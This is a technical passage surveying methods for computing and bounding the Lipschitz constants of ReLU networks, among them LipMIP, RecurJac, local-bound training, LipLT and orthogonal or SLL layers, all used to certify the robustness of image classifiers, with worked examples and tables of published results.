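A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off, so its Lipschitz constant over a region is the slope of the steepest linear piece there. LipMIP searches for that piece with a mixed-integer program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers.

Each hidden neuron gets a variable u for its input and a binary variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. LipMIP first computes limits l and h between which u must lie. If l is negative and h is positive, the neuron could be in either state, and two inequalities tie the state to the input:

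l·(1 − a) ≤ u ≤ h·a.

If a is 1, u must lie between 0 and h. If a is 0, u must lie between l and 0.

The neuron's output is u·a. A product of two variables is not linear, but four linear inequalities can replace it because a is either 0 or 1. If a quantity s lies between p and q, then y equals s·a exactly when

p·a ≤ y ≤ q·a and s − q·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ s − p·(1 − a).

LipMIP uses the same inequalities for the gradient, which lists the output's slope with respect to each input coordinate. The chain rule computes the gradient backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's weights and then by the on–off states of the neurons that feed into it. LipMIP uses the same binary variables for these states in the backward calculation as in the forward one, so a combination of active neurons can contribute to the slope only if some input in the region produces it.

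LipMIP maximizes the norm of the gradient. For a network with a single output and ℓ∞ input distances, the Lipschitz constant is the largest possible sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker can move every coordinate in whichever direction raises the output. For ℓ1 distances, which add up the changes to all coordinates, it is the largest single absolute value. Linear constraints and a few more binary variables can express either quantity. The ℓ2 norm contains squares, so LipMIP doesn't cover it. *LipBaB* (2021) uses branch-and-bound to compute exact local constants in any ℓp norm, including ℓ2. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses programs with quadratic terms, which give upper and lower bounds and, under certain conditions, the exact constant.

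A classifier with many classes needs a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the predicted class's score and each rival's. Jordan and Dimakis compared two ways of computing these constants on small networks with 100 classes. Computing them separately took 98 seconds on average and gave an average value of 72. A single program covering all rivals took about 6 seconds but gave an average value of 350, so it would certify much smaller radii.

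### The identity function and the point where both neurons switch

For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the slope is a₁ + a₂, where a₁ is the state of ReLU(x) and a₂ is the state of ReLU(−x). The constraints force a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0 when x is positive, and the reverse when x is negative. The slope is therefore 1 in both cases, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

The exception is x = 0. Both neurons then have an input of 0, and the inequalities allow either state for each neuron, so the program can set a₁ = a₂ = 1 and return 2. LipMIP therefore gives the correct answer of 1 on a region such as 1 to 3, but not on a region that contains 0.

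Jordan and Dimakis rule out such networks by assuming that the network is in "general position". For a network with one input, this means that no two neurons switch at the same point. Almost every choice of weights and biases meets this condition, so a tiny random change to the biases can restore it. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.01), for example, one neuron is on above 0 and the other below −0.01, and LipMIP returns 1. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(0.01 − x), both neurons are on between 0 and 0.01, so the slope there is 2, and LipMIP returns 2. LipMIP is exact for both altered networks, but the direction of a tiny change to one bias determines whether the constant is 1 or 2.

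Ordinary deep-learning software has a similar problem at such points. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. It therefore computes a slope of 2 at x = 0 for 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has a slope of 1.

### Network sizes and running times

Jordan and Dimakis tested LipMIP on networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. Each had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the regions were ℓ∞ neighbourhoods of radius 0.1. They used the exact constants to measure how much other methods overestimate.

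| Method | Average time | Excess over the exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 69 s | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional neuron states allowed | 0.23 s | 39% |
| Fast-Lip, which passes limits on the slopes through the layers | 0.002 s | 63% |
| LipSDP, converted from ℓ2 | 21 s | 114% |
| Product bound, converted from ℓ2 | less than 0.001 s | 213% |

The LipSDP figure comes from the LipSDP-Network version, which later turned out not to always be valid. The conversion to ℓ∞ puts both ℓ2 methods at a disadvantage. LipMIP's running time varied widely across cases, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds.

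Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, but it may save little time. On one set of networks trained on artificial data, the exact answer took 60 seconds on average, and a bound about 9% too high took 51.

LipMIP is too slow for even slightly larger networks. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran it on three-layer networks with 16 inputs. It finished in 16 seconds with 32 neurons per hidden layer, but with 64 it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Its upper bound at that point was 103, looser than the simple product bound of 33.

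Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to scale to large image classifiers. They recommend it for checking faster methods and for studying training, where a loose bound can mislead. In one experiment on a small network, training with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a common form of regularisation, gave a larger Lipschitz constant than training without regularisation. Training on adversarial examples reduced the constant the most.

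### Why an approximate answer can be just as hard

Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network with d inputs to within a factor of d^(1−c). The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time.

The proof converts a graph into a network. An independent set is a group of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and even approximating the size of the largest one is hard. For each vertex, the network has one input and one second-layer neuron. The neuron is active only if its vertex's input is close to 1 and every neighbour's input is close to −1, so two neighbouring vertices can't both have active neurons. The output weights make each active neuron add exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

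In a path a–b–c, for example, the neurons for a and c can both be on. The gradient is then (½, −1, ½), and the absolute values of its entries sum to 2, the size of the independent set {a, c}. For any graph, the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant equals the size of the largest independent set, so a good approximation of one would give a good approximation of the other.

### Deleting neurons that cannot switch

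Another method needs much less computation. It uses the limits on each neuron's input but doesn't search over the remaining combinations. Interval bound propagation computes these lower and upper limits layer by layer. If a neuron's upper limit is zero or below, its output is 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so it can't pass on any change. The method then deletes that neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows and columns never increases a matrix's norm, so the product of the smaller matrices' norms is never larger than the original product.

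The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x. Within a radius of 1 around x = 5, −x is always negative, so ReLU(−x) is always 0. Deleting that unit reduces the first weight matrix from the column (1, −1) to 1, and the second from the row (1, −1) to 1. The product of the two matrices' norms falls from 2 to 1, which is the exact local Lipschitz constant.

A local Lipschitz constant holds only within a neighbourhood of radius R, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the radius given by the margin and the local constant. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) includes this limit in its version of the certificate. Suppose a two-class classifier decides by the sign of this network's output. At x = 5, the score is 5 and the decision boundary is 5 away.

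| Neighbourhood radius R | Lipschitz bound | Score divided by bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Without local information, the bound of 2 would certify a radius of 2.5. A neighbourhood of radius 1 therefore gives a better constant but a smaller certified radius. At radius 5 the certificate is exact. Beyond 5, the neighbourhood contains inputs on both sides of zero, so either neuron can switch and the gain disappears. In a larger network, more neurons can switch as the neighbourhood grows. Once no neuron stays off throughout the neighbourhood, the method has nothing to delete and returns the original product.

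*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) computes local constants with a semidefinite program and includes a test that can show the result is exact. The program is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU neurons, so the method first constructs a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

### Bounding every slope: RecurJac and linear bound propagation

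Neurons that can switch still carry useful information, because the signs of the weights limit what they can do together. RecurJac uses these signs to bound every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input. In a network with one hidden layer, each entry is a sum over the hidden neurons of

outgoing weight × activation slope × incoming weight.

The activation slope is known for a neuron that can't switch and lies between 0 and 1 for one that can. Of the neurons with uncertain slopes, RecurJac includes only those that contribute positively when computing the upper limit on a Jacobian entry, and only those that contribute negatively when computing the lower limit.

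Near zero, where both neurons can switch, RecurJac gives the same bounds as LipSDP. The bound is 1 for |x|, where the two neurons' contributions to the derivative have opposite signs, and 2 for x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where they have the same sign.

In deeper networks, the slopes passed back from later layers are uncertain too. Sometimes the bounds on them are tight enough to show which state of a neuron gives the extreme value. RecurJac then fixes the neuron in that state, merges it into the preceding weight matrix, and repeats the process on the resulting shallower network. For a network with H layers, this takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues report local constants up to 100 times smaller than those from the best earlier method without this recursion.

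Shi and colleagues improve the treatment of the remaining uncertain neurons. Suppose the slope J arriving from later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the neuron may be on or off. After the neuron, the slope is either J or 0. RecurJac records only that it lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues keep its relationship to J, using the limits

0.5·J − 0.75 ≤ slope after the neuron ≤ 0.5·J + 0.75.

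The gap between the limits is now 1.5 instead of 3, and they prove that no other pair of straight lines is tighter. The method passes these linear limits backwards through the network, so uncertainties can still cancel in a later step. If time allows, it also splits an uncertain neuron into its on and off cases and bounds each separately.

Without splitting, this method gave a bound of 12.28 on the network with 32 neurons per layer, for which LipMIP had computed an exact constant of 12.13. Shi and colleagues also computed average ℓ∞ local constants around the first 100 test images of each image dataset. In the network names, 4C2F means four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

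| Dataset and network | Product bound | RecurJac's limits | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 2C2F | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2C2F | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4C2F | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4C2F | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

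All times are for the last method, without splitting. Splitting reduced the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397 but hardly changed it for the convolutional one.

On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the constant of 1.05 million is nearly 350 times smaller than the product but still far too large for a useful certificate. An image would need a margin of about 16,000 to be certified against ℓ∞ changes of 2/255.

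### Training with a local bound

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, put the deletion method into the training loop. RecurJac and semidefinite programs take too much computation to repeat for every image at every training step, but deletion needs only interval limits and matrix norms. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

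1. It computes limits for every neuron over the ℓ2 neighbourhood of each image.
2. It marks the neurons whose output can't change and deletes their rows and columns.
3. It estimates the norms of the reduced matrices with the power method and multiplies them to get a local constant L for each image.
4. It computes worst-case scores, in the simplest version by adding √2·L·ε to every rival class's score, where ε is the training radius.
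5. It updates the weights to make the correct class win even with these scores.

For a global bound, the power method needs one starting vector per layer, but with a local bound every image has its own reduced matrices. Huang and colleagues therefore save a vector for each image and layer and reuse it when that image comes up again. On CIFAR-10, two steps from saved vectors gave 54.3% certified accuracy, compared with 0.5% for two steps from random vectors and 51.6% for ten.

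They also change the activation function so that more neurons can be deleted. An ordinary ReLU is constant only below zero, while their clipped version is also constant above a threshold θ, learned separately for each neuron. Their small example has three inputs, two hidden layers that multiply the coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, an output that adds the coordinates, and θ = 1. At the input (1, −1, 0) with radius 0.1, the first coordinate stays above the threshold in both layers and the second stays below zero, so only the third can vary. The local bound is therefore 1, while the global product is 9√3, about 15.6.

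Huang and colleagues compared their method with two that train on global bounds. GloRo uses the product bound, and BCP combines that bound with interval limits on the neurons. Some of the networks use MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. The table gives clean accuracy, and certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset, network and activation | Global-bound training | Clean / certified | Local-bound training: clean / certified |
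|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F, ReLU | GloRo | 92.9% / 50.1% | 96.3% / 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F, ReLU | BCP | 65.7% / 51.3% | 70.7% / 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F, MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0% / 58.4% | 77.4% / 60.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F, ReLU | BCP | 28.7% / 20.0% | 30.8% / 20.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F, MaxMin | GloRo | 35.5% / 22.4% | 36.9% / 23.4% |

Local-bound training did better in every row, though on Tiny-ImageNet the certified gain was at most one percentage point. The local-bound figures for ReLU networks are the best of three runs, and the average for CIFAR-10 was 54.0%. In the MaxMin rows the two methods also use different training losses, so the local bound may not account for the whole difference.

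The local constants were only slightly smaller than the global ones. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU network, the local bound averaged 6.68 and the global bound was 7.89. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of test images, almost the same as BCP's 51.3%, and the local bound added 3.3 points. Clean accuracy was also five points higher than BCP's. Tsuzuku and colleagues had also estimated only a small gap between global and local constants on MNIST.

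In the same comparison, Huang and colleagues gained little by applying their local bound only after training. It raised a BCP network's certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. For a network trained on adversarial examples without any Lipschitz bound, the local bound was about 18,500 and certified accuracy was 0%.

### What local bounds add to training and certification time

On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training images (an epoch) took 69.8 seconds with local bounds, 26.0 with BCP and 6.5 with GloRo. Huang and colleagues trained for 800 epochs, which takes about 15.5 hours with local bounds on one V100 graphics processor. On Tiny-ImageNet, the increase over BCP was smaller, from 344 seconds per epoch with BCP to 399 with local bounds, on four processors.

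Certification with local bounds is slower than with a global constant because it requires separate matrix norms for each image, and the power method took 137 steps on average for one of the layers. But only 13.8% of CIFAR-10 images needed this extra calculation. The global bound already certified 51.0%, and the other 35.2% were either misclassified or open to a known attack.

Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took seven minutes, or about 0.04 seconds per image. Huang and colleagues also trained a 4C3F network to be easy to verify and checked it with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, which took about 150 hours, or 54 seconds per image. That network had a certified accuracy of 51.1% and a clean accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 53.5% and 70.1% for their own 4C3F network. This comparison is from 2021, and verifiers and the training methods designed for them have changed since.

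### A tighter global bound and a loss that targets the radius

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues returned to global bounds in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. Because a large margin alone does not make a network robust, their loss rewards the certified radius itself. For an image of class y, this is the smallest value over all rival classes i of

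(score of y − score of i) / L_yi,

where L_yi is a Lipschitz bound for the difference between the two scores. The loss applies this reward only to correctly classified images whose radius is below a chosen limit, 0.2 on CIFAR-10. A smooth approximation of the minimum lets every rival class influence training.

The Lipschitz bounds come from LipLT. If m₁ is ‖W₁‖ and m₂ is LipLT's bound for the first two linear layers, its bound for three is

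m₃ = ½‖W₃‖·m₂ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖·m₁ + ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖.

Replacing every norm of a product in this bound with the product of the norms would give the ordinary product bound. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to depth.

On their trained MNIST network, the bound on a score difference averaged 2,760 using the ordinary product with the usual factor of √2, and 64 using LipLT with separate constants for each pair of classes. At radius 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of test images, while LipLT certified 63.4%.

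The choice of bound also matters during training. On CIFAR-10, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues replaced LipLT with the ordinary product bound in training, keeping the architecture and loss the same. Clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 62.3% and certified accuracy from 64.2% to 54.7%. In the network trained with the product bound, the two bounds were nearly equal. Training had made the product bound accurate, but only by restricting the network so much that it classified worse.

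The paper compares the results with those of much larger 1-Lipschitz networks. LipConvnet uses orthogonal convolutions, AOL uses nearly orthogonal layers, and SLL uses layers derived by solving LipSDP's matrix condition in advance.

| CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 6C2F | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Huang and colleagues, 6C2F with MaxMin | 77.4% | 60.7% |
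| LipConvnet, 15 layers | 76.4% | 63.0% |
| SLL, small version, 27 layers | 71.2% | 62.6% |
| AOL, medium version | 71.1% | 63.8% |

An ordinary eight-layer ReLU network could therefore match or slightly beat these designs in 2023. But the comparison includes only the small version of SLL and the small and medium versions of AOL, and the lead over AOL is 0.4 percentage points.

The advantage did not carry over to Tiny-ImageNet. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues reached 18.0% certified accuracy there, compared with 23.4% for Huang and colleagues and 19.5% for the small SLL network, though they call their result on par with the best. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs of scores, so they used a looser bound for the last layer to save time. The method was also sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, reducing the weight of the radius term from 15 to 5 raised clean accuracy to 82.9% but left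 no image certified.

All these networks are small by current standards. The 6C2F network that Huang and colleagues describe has about 2.3 million parameters, and the networks whose Lipschitz constants LipMIP computed exactly have only dozens of hidden neurons. LipNeXt, the orthogonal network that holds the current ℓ2 records, scales to billions of parameters. The 2021 form of local-bound training would be hard to scale that far because it computes separate matrix norms for every image at every training step and stores a vector for every image and layer.

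## Orthogonal layers with sorting activations: making the product bound exact

Local bounds take extra computation for every image, which a network doesn't need if its product bound is already exact. Orthogonal layers are a natural starting point because they preserve Euclidean length, so each has norm 1 and the product of their norms is also 1. But alone they can only compute a linear function, so the network also needs a nonlinear activation that never flattens the function. Sorting meets this requirement, but ReLU doesn't because it is flat for negative inputs.

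### How ReLU flattens a constrained network

For a network with one output, the length of the gradient at a point is the steepest slope there. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation slope lies between 0 and 1, no step of backpropagation can lengthen the gradient. The slope therefore reaches the product bound of 1 only if no step shortens the gradient either. Researchers call this gradient norm preservation.

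Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a ReLU network can have this property almost everywhere only if it computes a linear function. Their argument starts at the output layer, whose weights wᵢ have a total length of at most 1. After the gradient passes back through the activations, with slopes dᵢ, its squared length is

Σ wᵢ²dᵢ².

This equals 1 only if dᵢ = 1 for every neuron with a nonzero weight, meaning each of those ReLUs is always on. The last activation then has no effect, so the last two weight matrices merge into one. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, down to the input. The proof covers every activation that acts on one neuron at a time, never decreases and has slope at most 1, including sigmoid and tanh.

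The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 and is not linear, so no such network can represent it. Dividing both weight matrices of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) by their norm, √2, gives |x|/2. The product bound falls from 2 to 1, but the true Lipschitz constant also falls, from 1 to ½, so the bound is still twice the true constant.

Anil and colleagues observed the same effect in MNIST classifiers they trained with orthonormal weights, scaled so that the Lipschitz constant could not exceed 10. The steepest slope they found in the ReLU network was closer to 8, while a sorting network came much nearer to 10. With the tightest constraint, about 10% of the ReLU neurons were on for every training image, so they added no nonlinearity on that data. Without a constraint, almost no neuron was on for more than 40% of the images.

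### Sorting pairs of values

Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (u, v) into (max(u, v), min(u, v)). Sorting only reorders values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It is still nonlinear because the order depends on the input.

With MaxMin, a network can compute |x| in three steps:

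1. Multiply x by the column (1, −1)/√2, which gives (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Apply MaxMin, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the row (1, −1)/√2, which gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Both matrices have norm 1 and MaxMin has Lipschitz constant 1, so the product bound is 1. The true Lipschitz constant of |x| is also 1, so the bound is exact.

A MaxMin network can also pass a value through unchanged. If x lies between −1 and 1 and is paired with 0, adding a bias of 2 to x makes it the larger of the two, so sorting never swaps them. A later bias can then subtract the 2.

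In more dimensions, an orthogonal layer followed by absolute values and another orthogonal layer folds the space along a flat surface, the way you fold a sheet of paper. Folding doesn't stretch the paper, but repeated folds can produce complicated shapes.

Anil and colleagues tested this on high-dimensional cone functions, whose slope is 1 almost everywhere. A perfect fit scores 1. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU networks scored 0.49, MaxMin networks 0.88, and networks that sort each whole layer 1.00. But sorting whole layers is often harder to train, and most later image classifiers of this type use MaxMin.

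### When the bound is exact, and when it is only valid

If every layer is a square orthogonal matrix and every activation sorts its inputs, the network's Jacobian is a product of orthogonal and permutation matrices, and is therefore orthogonal at almost every input. The product bound equals both the global Lipschitz constant and the local constant around every image, so a separate local calculation would not give a tighter bound.

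A classifier has to reduce thousands of coordinates to a few scores, so not every layer can be square. A narrowing layer can at best have orthonormal rows, so that it preserves some directions and discards the rest. If the layers only get narrower, the bound stays exact, because a product of such matrices and reorderings also has orthonormal rows.

A network that widens and then narrows can lose this property. Changing the last row in the |x| example to (1, 1)/√2 leaves every norm at 1, so the product bound is still 1. But the two sorted values now cancel, so the output is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

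A 1-Lipschitz network can have a loose bound. This often happens with spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The largest becomes 1, but the others can be much smaller, so the layer shrinks changes in its input along the corresponding directions.

Anil and colleagues measured this loss by training 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between their average outputs on real MNIST digits and on computer-generated ones. The largest difference any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of images. A higher result means the network uses more of the slope it is allowed.

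| Activation | Spectral normalisation | Orthonormal weights |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

All four networks had the same guaranteed limit of 1, but the best result was more than twice the worst.

### From free parameters to orthogonal matrices

An ordinary training step changes each weight separately, so an orthogonal matrix generally stops being orthogonal after one step. Most designs therefore train a matrix θ of free parameters and calculate the weights from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Two of these formulas begin by subtracting the transpose:

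A = θ − θᵀ.

The result is skew-symmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. If θ has rows (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).

The Cayley transform then computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

In the example, Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1 and the two are perpendicular, so Q is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by about 53 degrees.

The matrix exponential uses a series instead:

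Q = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

For the same A, the series gives a rotation of about 29 degrees in the other direction. In both formulas, transposing Q changes the sign of A, which turns Q into its inverse. The transpose of Q is therefore its inverse, so Q is orthogonal. Both formulas produce only rotations, so neither can produce a reflection.

The Björck–Bowie method repeatedly replaces W with 1.5·W − 0.5·WWᵀW, without needing a skew-symmetric matrix. Each repetition moves every nonzero singular value towards 1, as long as none starts above 1. For example, four repetitions take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. In *Orthogonium*, a software library for these layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) say that 12 to 25 repetitions are enough in practice.

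Training must repeat these calculations after every update and pass gradients back through them. Calculating Q once after training and storing it lets the layer run as fast as an ordinary one.

### Why convolutions are harder

Most image networks use convolutions, which apply one small kernel of weights at every position in the image. Written out as a matrix, a convolution on a 32×32 image with 64 channels (values per position) has about 4.3 billion entries, all determined by the 36,864 weights of a 3×3 kernel. The Cayley transform of such a matrix would take far too much computation, and the result would generally not be a 3×3 convolution.

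Normalising a convolution's kernel to length 1 does not guarantee that the convolution has norm 1, because copies of the kernel at neighbouring positions overlap. For example, the kernel (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, but when it slides along a constant signal, each output is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 times the input, so the convolution's norm is 1.4.

There are several ways around this, which Prach, Brau and colleagues, in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, describe and test:

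- BCOP builds a k×k kernel from 2k − 1 small matrices, each made orthogonal with the Björck–Bowie method. Combining very small orthogonal convolutions gives a larger orthogonal one.
- SOC applies the exponential series to a skew-symmetric convolution. It uses five terms in training and twelve afterwards, when the error is below one part in a hundred million.
- The Cayley and LOT layers use the Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency. On a 32×32 image with 64 channels, this gives 1,024 matrices of size 64×64. If all of them preserve length, so does the convolution.

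The BRO layer in the newer BRONet also works one frequency at a time, while LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal through the optimiser's update rule.

The Fourier methods must process a matrix for every frequency, so computation during training grows with image area and the cube of the number of channels. BCOP avoids the dependence on image area. SOC's computation grows only with the square of the number of channels, but SOC applies several convolutions instead of one.

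### Layers that shrink some directions

A layer can be 1-Lipschitz without preserving length. AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer, multiplies each column i of a free matrix P by

1 / √(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ).

The entries of PᵀP measure how much the columns overlap. If the columns are perpendicular, the formula only scales them to length 1, so the result is orthonormal. If they overlap, it shrinks them enough to keep the matrix norm at or below 1. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the rescaled version has singular values 1 and 0.41, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz but shrinks inputs along one direction by more than half.

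CPL, the convex potential layer, is a residual layer, which means that it adds its result to its own input:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

LipSDP's slope inequality is enough to show that this is 1-Lipschitz. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs to the layer, and Δu and Δz the resulting differences before and after the ReLU. Expanding the squared length of the output difference, and using the fact that Wᵀ stretches Δz by at most ‖W‖, gives

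‖output difference‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − (4/‖W‖²) · Σ Δzᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δzᵢ).

The slope inequality makes every term of the sum zero or positive, so the output difference is never longer than Δx.

With a single input, weight 1 and no bias, the CPL layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is −|x|. The slope is always 1 or −1, so ReLU can preserve gradient norm if the input also bypasses it. Anil and colleagues' theorem does not cover this layer because it assumes that layers are applied in sequence, with no bypass. MaxMin is also a CPL layer. Setting W to the row (−1, 1)/√2 and the bias to 0 turns (u, v) into (max(u, v), min(u, v)).

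### Turning the semidefinite condition into weights

SLL and Sandwich layers include LipSDP's multipliers, one per neuron, as parameters that are trained together with the weights. The layers are constructed so that every setting of the parameters satisfies the semidefinite condition.

SLL extends CPL by giving each neuron its own step size:

x − 2WᵀT⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix with entries

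tᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qᵢ/qⱼ,

and the numbers qᵢ are positive and trainable. The expansion used for CPL shows that this layer is 1-Lipschitz if T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. The formula for tᵢ guarantees this. After rescaling by the qᵢ, every diagonal entry of T − WWᵀ is large enough to outweigh the other entries in its row, and a symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues. In LipSDP's terms, neuron i has the multiplier 2/tᵢ, and the bound on the squared Lipschitz constant is 1.

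A Sandwich layer has no residual path. It computes

√2 · AᵀΨ ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive trainable numbers. A and B are two parts of one matrix with orthonormal rows, so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The squares of the entries of Ψ are the LipSDP multipliers.

If A is the column (1, 1)/√2, B is the column (1, −1)/√2, Ψ is the identity and the bias is 0, the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The product of its two weight matrices' norms is 2, but the layer is guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. LipSDP gives the same improvement when applied to |x| after training.

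The layer also shares LipSDP's weakness on x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). It could compute this function only if A and B were both (1, −1)/√2, but the condition on them rules that out.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to residual blocks with several inner layers, whereas SLL allows only one. Juston and colleagues factor the large semidefinite matrix into a chain of smaller blocks and choose the weights so that no block has a negative eigenvalue. The blocks follow nearly the same recursion that ECLipsE uses to check a finished network. They say their formulas can produce essentially every set of weights that satisfies the semidefinite condition. They report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL on 121 tabular datasets, which is only weak evidence of how the method would perform on large image classifiers.

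### Seven layers with equal training time

Published results for these layers are hard to compare because every layer does better with a larger network and longer training. In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared seven layers by placing each in the same convolutional architecture, with MaxMin activations and the same loss. They trained each network for 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. They tested four sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and used 16 random trials to tune the learning rate and weight decay for each setting.

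The table gives the best certified accuracy that a network of any size reached at ℓ2 radius 36/255, and that network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has similar images but 100 classes. Imagenette has larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

| Layer | Orthogonal | CIFAR-10 clean / certified | CIFAR-100 certified | Tiny-ImageNet certified | Imagenette certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
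| SOC | yes | 76.9% / 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | no | 76.8% / 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | yes | 76.6% / 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | not reported |
| SLL | no | 75.3% / 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | no | 73.7% / 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | yes | 74.6% / 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | yes | 74.2% / 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

Orthogonal layers come both first and last on CIFAR-10, so orthogonality does not explain the ranking. Prach and colleagues considered whether layers that shrink some directions might train badly because gradients shrink during backpropagation, but they found no evidence of this. They give more weight to whether a layer has a path that passes its input through unchanged, as SOC, CPL and SLL do. AOL and LOT have no such path but start training close to the identity, and they generally did better than BCOP and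 Cayley.

The largest networks often did worse than medium ones because they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours. With more training time, the ranking might change.

The layers differ more in training time and memory than in accuracy. CPL took slightly longer per epoch than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. BCOP, Cayley and LOT were much slower, and the largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory. After training, BCOP and AOL run as fast as ordinary convolutions, while CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer. Certifying an image takes one run of the network with any of these layers. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, and SOC where more computation is available.

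For comparison, the ordinary eight-layer ReLU network that Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues trained with LipLT reached 64.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. That would rank fourth in this table, although the network's training budget was different.

Prach and colleagues left Sandwich layers out of their main comparison, and newer software has changed how much time and memory some layers need. Boissin and colleagues extend BCOP with a layer called AOC, which takes at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution when training on ImageNet with batches of 256 images. Their version of SOC calculates the exponential of the kernel once per update, whereas the original applies the exponential series to every image. This saves memory, but the speed gain is limited because the resulting kernel is larger. They do not compare certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers in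 their 2026 survey and refer readers to the 2024 comparison.

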